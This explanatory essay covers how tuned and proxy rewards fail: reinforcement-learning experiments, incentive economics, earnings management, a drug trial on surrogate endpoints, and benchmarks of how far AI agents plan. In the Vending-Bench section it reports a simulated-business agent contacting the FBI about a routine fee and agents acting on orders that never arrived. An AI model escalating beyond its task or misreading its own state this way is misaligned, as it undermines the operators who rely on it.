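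With the designer's own reward, the bird ate fewer than two worms on average in 200,000 steps, and an agent moving at random did about 700 times better. The bird probably failed because it expected to find food again where it had just found a worm. Under the rules of the world, the next worm always appeared in another corridor, and the bird had to eat that one before any worm could return to the first place. A bird that kept going back would therefore wait forever, and long-range planning only made it more persistent.

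The tuned reward brought the bird to about 65 per cent of the unbounded agent's rate without improving its memory or its model of the world. It gave doing something new a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147, so most of what the bird pursued was something its designer didn't care about.

Sorg and colleagues built these worlds to expose particular limitations, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of how large they would be elsewhere. They also tested a standard problem, in which a learner swings a jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. Rewarding the height of the tip shortened learning at every level of detail in the learner's value estimates except the coarsest. This is better evidence that the method is useful beyond specially built examples.

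### A reward fitted to one agent and one world

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the agent's abilities, but the rewards in these experiments often change it because they steer the agent towards the best behaviour it can manage. These rewards therefore depend on what the agent can do, and *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives an example in which they are very sensitive to the agent's abilities.

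An agent learns by trial and error on a grid with a supply of worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish is worth 1. To catch a fish, the agent has to carry a worm past several barriers without eating it, and learning to do this takes about 12,000 steps. Sorg searched for the best reward for agents with lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

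For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward made worms very attractive and fish very unpleasant, the reverse of the designer's preferences. The agent could have learned to fish, but too late to benefit. At 26,000 steps, the best reward instead made fish attractive and worms unpleasant, so that the agent wouldn't eat its bait. With the best version of the designer's own reward, agents didn't start fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

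If a designer tuned the reward for a lifetime of 25,000 steps and then ran the agent for 50,000, the agent would keep avoiding fish long after fishing had become worthwhile. Agents that acted at random more often needed a longer lifetime for fishing to be worthwhile, because they were more likely to eat the bait on the way.

Tuned rewards aren't always this fragile. Sorg and colleagues tested an agent in one world with a dark room, where it couldn't tell its position, and in another with a strong fan that blew it off course. A penalty for entering places where its predictions often failed taught it to go round both obstacles. When they swapped the rewards tuned for the two worlds, the agent did as well as before in the dark-room world and only 3 per cent worse in the windy one. The rewards probably carried over because both were based on the agent's own prediction errors rather than on rooms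 or fans. However, both worlds used the same agent, with the same basic weakness.

A designer can respond to a learner's changing abilities by changing the reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) considers a designer who chooses the reward again each time the learner's behaviour changes. In one of its proofs, the learner starts out choosing at random, and the designer penalises a single bad act. Once the learner drops that act, the designer also penalises the next worst one. This keeps the reward suited to the learner, but the designer has to keep watching the learner and know which acts are bad in the long run.

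Finding a good reward takes a great deal of experience. Singh and colleagues simulated thousands of reward functions over whole lifetimes, and tastes evolve through natural selection over many generations. Both processes tune rewards only to conditions that occurred during the search. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that engineers who write rewards by hand have a similar problem, because they check that a reward works in the situations they have thought of, and the agent later meets others. A reward may then fail as conditions change or as the agent gets better at pursuing it.

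Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the agent treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and act cautiously in unfamiliar ones. Samuelson and Swinkels give people similar advice about their own tastes. A pregnant woman has some reason to trust an unexplained craving, since selection has probably favoured tastes for nutrients the child needs. She has less reason to trust an urge to put on 20 pounds before winter, because she knows famine is much less likely now than when the urge evolved. She can make this distinction only if she knows something about how her tastes came about, and the simulated birds had no such knowledge of their rewards.

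## How a proxy fails once it is pursued

A tuned reward is useful to its designer only while the behaviour that earns it also leads to the goal. This can stop being true when the environment changes. It can also stop being true in an unchanged environment, if the agent finds ways to raise the proxy that do nothing for the goal or damage it.

### A taste that outlives its winters

Eating in autumn was worth 0.324 expected offspring only because fat helped an animal survive the winter. If winters become so mild that fat and lean animals both survive with probability 0.8, every animal has 0.96 expected offspring and eating adds nothing. The taste for fatty food still has a strength of 0.324, so the animal still eats, accepting the foraging penalty of 0.1 and giving up an hour of nest-building worth 0.2.

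The animal is trying no harder than its ancestors did, and it has found no new way to satisfy the proxy. It can lose at most 0.324 on any one choice, provided the food itself does no harm, because the taste never outweighs anything worth more than that. An agent that searches for better ways to satisfy a proxy can lose much more.

### More of the measure, less of the value

Suppose an employee has ten units of effort a year to divide among three tasks. Each unit spent on ordinary selling adds 1 to this year's sales figure and 1 to the firm's long-run value. Each unit spent training new staff adds 3 to long-run value but nothing to this year's sales figure. Each unit spent talking customers into contracts they will regret adds 2 to the sales figure but subtracts 1 from long-run value.

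| How the employee spends ten units | This year's measure | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across A, B and C | 10 | 10 |
| All on A | 10 | 10 |
| All on B | 0 | 30 |
| All on C | 20 | −10 |

Before the firm pays anyone by the measure, its employees might all spread their effort evenly but differ in how hard they work. Someone who puts in 6 units of effort scores 6 and is worth 6 to the firm, and someone who puts in 12 scores 12 and is worth 12. An analyst who studied these employees would find that the measure equalled long-run value in every case.

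The firm then introduces a bonus for the sales figure. If everyone still works ten units, the bonus can only change how they divide them, and for any division of ten units

long-run value = 30 − 2 × measure

so each point an employee gains on the measure by moving effort around costs the firm 2 points of value. The analyst's correlation was real, but it came from differences in how much people worked, whereas the bonus changes what they work on.

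Banning task C would help only partly, because the firm can lose half the value without anyone doing anything harmful. An employee who splits ten units of effort evenly between A and B scores 5 and produces 20 in value. With a bonus for the score, the same employee puts all ten units into A, scores 10 and produces 10 in value.

The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar pattern in monetary policy in 1975. A statistical relationship that has held for years tends to break down once the authorities use it to control the economy. Goodhart's law is better known in a later and broader wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, which is too strong if taken literally. If task C didn't exist and training added only 0.5 per unit, the bonus would move effort from training to selling and the firm would gain. How much damage a target does depends on what else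 the agent can do with its effort, whether the agent is a salesman or a language model trained on immediate ratings.

### When the best bonus is no bonus

Economists have worked out how strong a reward should be when it covers only part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever is on the test. (In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils answers to the state tests in order to improve her own rating, which is task C in a pure form.)

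In their model of this dispute, nobody can measure the teaching of higher-order thinking at all. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, or the test is free of random error, the best bonus for each unit of basic skills is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking skills, and d is how much effort on thinking skills each extra unit on basic skills displaces. Suppose B₁ is 2 and B₂ is 3. If the tasks don't interfere with each other, d is 0 and the bonus should be 2. If each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from thinking skills, d is 0.5 and the bonus should be 0.5. If it takes a full hour, d is 1 and the bonus should be −1, so the school should discourage work on basic skills, which it can measure, even though they are valuable. If teaching one makes the other easier, d is negative. With d at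 −0.5, the bonus should be 3.5.

If the test has random error and the teacher dislikes risk, the bonus moves closer to zero. But the displacement term is present even when the test measures basic skills perfectly.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result, a home remodelling contractor divides a single supply of attention between working carefully and finishing on time. Only finishing on time can be measured. The job is worthless without some care, and the contractor is willing to work up to a point without a bonus. If the homeowner offers even a tiny bonus for finishing on time, the contractor puts all attention into speed and the job is worthless. With a fixed wage, the contractor is indifferent about how to divide the work and will do as the homeowner asks, so the best contract has no bonus.

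Real contractors would not abandon all care for a tiny bonus. They do in the model because an hour spent on either task tires them equally, so even a slight difference in pay shifts all their effort to the better-paid task. The milder prediction, that bonuses will be rare where important parts of the work are hard to measure, is more believable. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that homeowners seldom write bonuses for punctuality into their contracts, while commercial builders' clients, who can specify and check quality more easily, often do. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void any agreed deadline. Prendergast (1999), surveying the research on incentives, predicts more generally that employers will not usually tie pay in complex jobs to explicit measures.

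Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that contracts that pay an agent for something other than the employer's objective generally fall short of the best possible outcome, even when the agent doesn't mind risk. In his model, the agent works hard on the wrong occasions. For example, a salesman paid by the number of orders will work hardest in the weeks when orders come easily, although a visit to a doubtful customer in a slow week may be worth more to the firm.

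Besides weakening the bonus, an employer can give the measurable tasks to one worker, who is paid by results, and the rest to another, who is paid a fixed wage. It can also let the agent own the long-run value. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the others. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit reward for either sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the building or the regular customers loses money later, so strong rewards for this year's sales do little harm. A salaried manager bears no such loss, so the company keeps the reward for sales low.

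### Managers who inflate earnings that fool nobody

A share is a claim on all of a firm's future earnings, but managers who care about the share price may still sacrifice the future. Many economists argued that such managers have no reason to do this, because investors would notice and mark the shares down. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, built a model in which managers do it even though investors are never fooled.

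In the model, a firm's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a temporary part, which is noise. Nobody sees the two parts separately, so investors use this year's earnings to help forecast all later ones. A manager can raise this year's earnings by borrowing from next year's, for instance by cutting customer service or by raising prices and losing loyal customers. Investors can't observe the borrowing. The first dollar borrowed reduces next year's earnings by a dollar plus normal interest, and each further dollar reduces them by more. The manager will sell some of his shares at today's price, perhaps because of a takeover, so he cares about that price.

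He keeps borrowing until the cost of the last dollar reaches

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

Here c′(b) is the amount by which the last dollar borrowed reduces next year's earnings, r is the return investors require, π is the fraction of his shares that the manager sells now, and α is the weight investors give this year's earnings when they forecast later ones. If π is zero, the right-hand side is 1 + r and the manager borrows nothing. If r is 0.1, π is 0.1 and α is 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.83. The manager will then give up as much as $1.83 next year for $1 now, so he turns down hidden investments that would return up to 83 per cent.

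A hypothetical example shows why the manager can't stop borrowing from future earnings. Suppose his firm's true earnings are $100 million a year, and every year he borrows $10 million at a cost of $14.7 million the next year. The firm reports 100 + 10 − 14.7 = $95.3 million. Investors know that managers do this, so they add back $4.7 million and value the firm correctly.

If the manager didn't borrow this year, the firm would report $85.3 million. Investors would make their usual adjustment, conclude that true earnings had been only $90 million, and lower their forecast for every later year by $5 million. At a required return of 10 per cent, this would take $50 million off the value of the firm. In fact, not borrowing would be worth over $3 million to the firm, since it saves next year's repayment. But a manager who owns 1 per cent of the firm and sells a tenth of those shares would be about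 $30,000 worse off.

Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Managers and investors would both prefer that managers didn't inflate earnings and investors didn't suspect them of it, but if investors stopped suspecting it, managers could gain by inflating earnings to fool them.

The model contradicts the economist Michael Jensen, who held that managers are short-sighted when they care too little about share prices. Jensen pointed to evidence that share prices usually rise when firms announce new investments. Stein replies that managers who insist on very high returns announce only excellent projects, so share prices should rise on those announcements even if firms pass up many good projects. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* gives another reason for optimism: even shareholders who plan to sell soon gain from a long-term investment, because the share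 price rises before the investment pays off. This reasoning applies to a new factory, which investors can see, but not to better customer service, which looks like higher costs in the accounts.

Stein expects the problem to be worse in mature firms than in young ones, because α is low when current earnings are a poor guide to the future. Investors don't judge a biotechnology firm without a product by this year's profit, for example. He also admits that the theory is hard to confirm from company accounts, because the investments managers are most likely to sacrifice don't appear in them. Aghion and Stein (2008) later treated a firm's choice between growth and profit margins as a multitask problem like the teacher's, in which investors shift their attention from one to the other.

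### What financial executives admit to

If accounts can't reveal the sacrifice, researchers can ask the executives who make it. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) emailed a questionnaire to 3,174 financial executives and distributed paper copies at a conference. They got answers from 401 firms, a response rate of about 10 per cent, and interviewed further executives in person. Of those surveyed, 78 per cent said they would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth.

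One question was what the executive's own company might do, within the accounting rules, if it were about to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter.

| Action | Agree or strongly agree |
|---|---|
| Cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance | 79.9% |
| Delay a new project, at a small sacrifice in value | 55.3% |
| Book revenue now if either quarter would be justified | 40.4% |
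| Draw down reserves | 27.9% |
| Change accounting assumptions | 7.9% |

Executives were much more willing to change what the firm did than how it kept its books. Changing what the firm does costs the owners more, because a bookkeeping adjustment leaves the research and machinery intact. The survey took place soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and one executive explained that auditors can question a firm's accounting but not its ordinary business decisions.

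Another question described a project that would return 16 per cent to a firm whose capital cost 12 per cent. Taking it would lower earnings from $2.00 a share to $1.90, which would still exactly match what analysts expected. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at only 80 per cent.

Their reasons resemble the investors' reasoning in Stein's model. Most firms can find an extra cent or two when they need it, so a firm that misses its target by a cent must have run out of ways to do so. About 81 per cent said that missing a target creates uncertainty about the firm's prospects, and 60 per cent said that outsiders might suspect unknown problems. One compared a missed target to seeing one cockroach and assuming there are hundreds behind the walls. Most thought they were choosing the lesser evil, and given how investors react, they may well have been right.

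These answers concern hypothetical cases, and only a tenth of the executives surveyed replied. Some may have repeated what they learned in business school, and others may have kept quiet about things they do. Cuts to research or advertising can also be sensible if the spending was wasteful, and Jensen would see many of them that way. The answers about delaying a project are harder to dismiss, because the question specified that the delay would lose value. In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, the same researchers claim that firms trying to hit earnings targets destroy more value than the recent high-profile frauds did. The survey supports the claim that the practice is common much better than it supports any comparison in dollars, because the executives described their sacrifices as small or moderate and gave no figures.

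### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

Medicine offers stronger evidence, because doctors can assign a treatment at random and count the deaths. After a heart attack, patients who have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles are more likely than others to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these extra beats. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a trial, known as CAST, that tested whether suppressing the beats would improve survival.

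The researchers first gave each patient a drug and admitted only those whose extra beats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or take a placebo. So the proxy was known to respond to treatment in every participant.

NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heart rhythms, but 43 patients on the drugs died this way and 16 on placebo did. The researchers had stopped both drugs early. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90 per cent on the drugs and 95 per cent on placebo. It advises against giving either drug to patients like these, even though the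 drugs may suppress the extra beats at first.

When the final results appeared, no one knew why the drugs killed people. The two groups had about the same number of fainting episodes, repeat heart attacks and cases of non-fatal heart failure, so a doctor who watched for these as well as for extra beats would still have thought the drugs were harmless.

The doctors in this case pursued the proxy in good faith, because they believed that improving it would help their patients live. But some drugs, like task C, improve the proxy and harm the patient by another route, and even an honest search for drugs that suppress extra beats will find them along with the good ones.

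### Why correlation is not enough

Suppose, with invented figures, that 12 per cent of heart patients with frequent extra beats die within a year, compared with 4 per cent of those with few. A drug then removes the extra beats from every patient in the high-risk group. If the beats cause the whole difference, deaths in that group fall to 4 per cent. If the beats are only a sign of a damaged heart, deaths stay at 12 per cent. If they are only a sign and the drug itself kills another 5 per cent, deaths rise to 17 per cent. A doctor can't use the correlation before treatment to predict which of these will happen, because it was the same in all three cases.

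The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test in 1989, in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. A surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome a trial is really about. Prentice required it to be informative about the true outcome and also to satisfy

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. In words, once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the true outcome. Everything the treatment does to the outcome then shows up in the surrogate.

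The extra heartbeats fail this test badly. Among patients with equally few of them, those whose count was low because of the drug were more likely to die than those whose count was low without it. The sales figure also fails, because its value to the firm depends on how the employee earned it. A score of 10 is worth 10 to the firm if it comes from ten units spread evenly, but −5 if it comes from five units of task C.

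Prentice's criterion is demanding, and to check it, researchers need the data they hoped to avoid waiting for, on the true outcome under the treatment in question. A surrogate that meets the criterion for one drug may fail it for the next, because a new drug can have effects that the old one didn't.

### Many short-term measures in one index

A single measurement is unlikely to capture everything a treatment does, but a set of them might. This is the idea of Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019) in *The Surrogate Index*. They use two sets of data. An experiment provides short-term outcomes for people who did and did not get a treatment. An older set of records provides both short-term and long-term outcomes for other people. From the records, the researchers estimate the average long-term outcome for each combination of short-term ones:

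index(s) = E[Y | S = s]

where Y is the long-term outcome and S the set of short-term measures. They then calculate the index for everybody in the experiment and compare the averages of the two groups.

Suppose the index for a job-training programme uses a single short-term measure, whether a person has a job after 18 months. In the old records, people who had a job at that point went on to be employed 70 per cent of the time over nine years, and those who did not, 30 per cent. In the experiment, 60 per cent of the trainees and 50 per cent of the others have a job after 18 months. The index averages 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 for the trainees and 50 for the others, so the programme should raise employment over nine years by 4 percentage points.

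The estimate is right if three things hold:

- Nothing else distinguishes the treated people from the untreated ones, which random assignment takes care of.
- The treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. This is Prentice's criterion, applied to the whole set.
- The short-term measures predict the long-term outcome in the experiment as they did in the old records.

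The last two conditions closely match the two ways a proxy can fail. The mild winters broke the link between fat and survival, as a change in the labour market might break the link between an early job and a later one. Task C and the heart drugs affected long-run results through a route the proxy didn't measure.

Athey and her co-authors tested the method on a multi-site job-training experiment in California that already had nine years of employment data. They could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years using only employment rates from the first year and a half. The estimates agreed well with the effects that researchers later observed, and their standard errors were 35 per cent smaller. The index can give a more precise estimate than the real outcome because it leaves out later chance events unrelated to the training. The paper also shows how to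 bound the bias if the treatment has an effect that the index misses.

This is encouraging evidence about measuring a programme, but the people who ran it were not trying to raise the index. If the state had paid them by the index, they might have placed trainees in jobs that lasted 19 months. Combining several measures makes this harder, since they would have to move all of them together. A determined agent can still look for the easiest way to do so, and the old records contain nobody whose job was arranged to raise the index.

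### Letting a slow measure correct a fast one

Giving up proxies altogether would usually be worse, because long-run outcomes arrive too late and too rarely to guide decisions. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a business whose only feedback is whether it eventually goes bankrupt. The owner couldn't tell from that which of millions of decisions was to blame.

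The essay recommends thinking of such systems as having two levels. A fast inner measure, such as a firm's count of daily users, guides most of the system's behavior, although it may guide it wrongly. A slow outer measure, such as bankruptcy or reproduction, is hard to cheat and occasionally eliminates systems whose inner measures have misled them.

One of its examples is a 2018 DeepMind project in which teams of artificial agents learned to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. The true goal was to win, but a single result at the end of a match is very little to learn from, so each agent learned from points it earned during play. An agent trained only on points might collect many of them while its team lost, so the researchers added a slower process. They kept a population of 30 agents and from time to time replaced those that won least with altered copies of those that won most.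 The alterations included changes to how much each kind of point counted in an agent's training, so winning determined which points the agents learned to pursue.

A firm can do something similar without replacing anyone. Suppose it pays the employee with three tasks 1 for each unit of this year's measure and w for each unit of long-run value. A unit of effort then earns 1 + w on task A, 3w on task B and 2 − w on task C. At w = 0.5 all three earn 1.5. At any higher w, the employee earns most by putting all their effort into training (task B), as the firm wants. If employees don't mind risk, only the expected payment matters to them, so the firm doesn't need to measure long-run value for everyone. It can measure it for one employee in ten, chosen at random, and pay that employee just over 5 per unit instead of paying everyone just over 0.5.

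The delay raises the payment required. If the review comes three years later and the employee discounts by a factor of 0.8 a year, the payment has to be almost 10 per unit. An error of 1 unit in the review would then change the employee's pay by about as much as ten units of this year's sales would. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by how much they distort effort and how much risk they carry. Slow measures often distort effort less but carry more risk, which is a reason to use them sparingly alongside a fast one. An employee who learns by trial and error, without understanding the scheme, would also have trouble connecting a rare payment with something done three years earlier.

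The essay suggests that there may be no better way to pay executives than by the share price, since no set of simple numbers captures what they do. Stein's model is a reason for caution, because the share price is itself a forecast that investors base partly on current earnings, and a manager who will soon sell his shares can influence it as he could any other proxy. The franchisee's stake works better because he keeps the restaurant.

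How quickly a slow measure corrects a proxy also varies widely. If 99 per cent of the animals in the mild-winter example have the old taste, offspring inherit it, and foraging still does harm equal to losing 0.1 offspring, then animals with the taste leave 0.86 offspring each and those without it leave 0.96. At those rates, the taste takes 42 generations to fall into the minority. Correction may be even slower among firms. A large company can take decades to fail, and according to the essay, successful firms can't copy themselves as animals can, so whatever made them successful often disappears with them.

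In CAST, counting deaths, the slow measure, revealed the harm in less than a year, but only because the researchers had given some of the patients a placebo. Some heart patients die even without the drug, so a doctor with no comparison group who lost 8 in 100 within ten months would have had little reason to blame it.

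## How far ahead AI agents plan

How far ahead an AI agent can plan affects both how much it needs a proximate reward and how much harm it can do by pursuing one. A salesman who can plan the whole year will find more ways to inflate the year's sales figure than one who thinks only about today's customer, but the same foresight would help him build up the firm's long-run value if he had a reason to.

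Researchers use "long-horizon" for several different abilities. A clerk who adds up 10,000 receipts without a mistake works for days and takes thousands of steps, but never has to think beyond the next receipt. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate in four moves may need only a minute, but the choice is deep because the first move depends on a consequence several moves away. Most published figures on AI agents measure working time or the number of error-free steps, and they are easy to mistake for measures of depth.

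### Hours of human work

The best-known figures on working time come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the result. An AI agent tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. With t for the human time, the curve has the form

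chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time. For an invented agent with h at 2 hours and β at 1, the chance is 80 per cent on a half-hour task and 20 per cent on an eight-hour one.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. That 50 per cent is an average, and success rates varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

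By early 2026 the tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

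METR has since extended the tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

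The horizons also depend on how accurately METR has estimated the time people need for each task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

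### Why a long task need not be a deep one

Some long tasks may require memory but very little planning ahead. Suppose a program has 200 faults that would take a person two working days to repair. An agent can run the program, fix the first error it reports and run it again. After 200 rounds, the agent has finished a 16-hour task without ever looking beyond the current error. METR gives this kind of debugging as a typical long task because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

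METR excludes jobs like the clerk's. It counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them. But some of the remaining tasks may reward foresight, such as choosing how to store data that later parts of the program will need, while others reward persistence. We can't tell from a single horizon which ability the agent used.

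A task's difficulty depends on the type of work as well as its length. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the success rate of the company's agents on its own research tasks rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. By type of work, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

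On these figures, the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed half the time is no more than a few hours, well short of 16. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from data of this kind that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do in real research. Limited foresight could contribute to the gap, but so could missing background knowledge, since METR's tasks come with complete instructions and most office work does not. The gap is therefore good evidence against treating 16 hours as a general measure of ability, but little evidence of how far ahead the agents plan.

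### Many steps without a mistake

An agent can also fail at a long task while knowing what to do at every step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Sinha and co-authors, isolates this kind of failure. A model gets a list that pairs words with numbers. On each turn it receives some of the words, looks up their numbers and adds those numbers to a running total. The instructions supply both the plan and the facts, so any failure comes from carrying out the plan.

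If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

The illusion in the paper's title is that an improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy on single steps looks negligible, when it lets the agent finish tasks ten times as long.

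Sinha and co-authors found that larger models kept a running total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the earlier conversation already contained some. When the researchers planted errors in the record to test this, accuracy dropped. Making the models bigger did not fix the problem, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not have it.

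Real agents can repair some of their mistakes, which lets them complete longer tasks. If an agent is right 99 per cent of the time and catches nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error. It can then take about 693 steps, instead of 69, before its chance of success falls to half. A coding agent that runs good tests after every change can catch errors this way without having to foresee anything.

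### Running a vending machine for a year

Simulated businesses come closer to testing foresight, because agents must order stock before it runs out. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, gave AI agents $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The agents had to find suppliers, order goods, set prices and collect the cash. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most on average, more than a person who tried the same task, but every model had runs in which the business collapsed.

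Several collapses began when an agent assumed that an order had arrived. It then found that it could not stock the machine, and it never resumed normal business. One agent reported the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Players of the beer game also lost track of beer that was on its way, but they kept trading. The agents' breakdowns did not become more likely once the model's memory was full, so forgetting alone does not explain them.

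A second version of the test covers a simulated year and again starts with $500. Claude Opus 4.5 finished with about $5,000 on average in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could bring in about $63,000.

An agent could get from $5,000 to $8,000 by planning further ahead, bargaining harder with suppliers, or avoiding breakdowns, so its final balance doesn't show which it did. A more informative test would be to lengthen the delivery time from three days to three weeks, tell the agent, and check whether it starts ordering earlier. An agent that orders only when the shelves look empty would fail this test immediately, however well it bargained.

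### Attractive first steps that lead nowhere

A study of planning depth has to show that later consequences change an agent's first choice. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to show this with language models that answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which labelled links connect people, places and things.

An agent might be asked, for example, to name the mayor of the city where a certain novel's author was born. It starts at the novel and should follow the links to the author, the birthplace and the mayor. The novel also has a link to the city where its story takes place, which looks promising because the question asks for a city's mayor, but it leads to the wrong one. The agent sees every available link, and the part of the graph it works in always contains a path to the answer, so missing information can't explain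 a wrong choice.

Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a link. In every case a language model supplies the judgments.

- Greedy choice scores each available link and takes the best.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores and extends them all.
- Lookahead follows each link for two steps, taking the best-scoring link at the second, and compares the totals.
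- FLARE, their own method, simulates many paths of up to three steps and judges each path as a whole.

Here, a myopic trap is a first step that is among the best by the step score but leads to a much worse position than some alternative, because the answer is either out of reach or much further away. The first three columns of figures in the table are averages over three sets of questions. The last column gives the share of correct answers on one of those sets, in which most questions need two to four steps, averaged over four models and two agent designs.

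| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The trap rates are less striking than they look because Wang and colleagues defined a trap partly by the same score that greedy choice follows, so greedy choice was bound to fall into many of them. The greedy rate of 55.6 per cent measures how often the step score is misleading at the start. The comparison with lookahead is more useful, because both methods use the same kind of score and lookahead also applies it one step later. That extra step more than halved the rate.

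To test whether the first step was to blame, Wang and colleagues chose it for the agent. The methods performed equally well after a forced correct first step, and all of them failed after a forced trap. This is the right kind of experiment because it changes one choice and leaves the rest to the agent, but the researchers report it without figures.

Their other results show that the claim about traps can't hold for every question. Beam search fell into a trap 69.9 per cent of the time on the easiest set of questions. If traps always led to wrong answers, it could have answered at most 30.1 per cent correctly, but with the smallest model and the simpler agent design it answered 77.1 per cent correctly. Perhaps only some questions contained traps, or the agent could recover from many of them. Beam search also fell into more traps than greedy choice and still got more answers right, so accuracy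 must depend on more than the first step.

The problems are also short. Those in the easiest set need only one or two steps, so a correct first step is at least half the solution. An experiment of this size can show that a language model's quick judgment overlooks the step after next, but not how the model would behave over fifty steps.

### Three theorems about greedy choice

Wang and colleagues also prove three propositions that they believe explain the failures. Each applies to any agent that gives every act a score, whatever the score means.

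A greedy agent can do arbitrarily worse than the best agent (Proposition 3.1). If the score is higher for act a than for act b in some state, one can build a world in which a leads to no reward and b leads to a reward of M on the next step. The greedy agent takes a and gets 0, while the best agent takes b and gets M, which can be any positive number.

Proposition 3.2 extends this to beam search. An agent that keeps the eight best partial paths fails in a world with nine decoys, each with a score of 1, and one good act with a score of 0. Decoys fill all eight places, so the agent drops the good act before it has seen the reward. A wider beam fails in the same way if there are more decoys.

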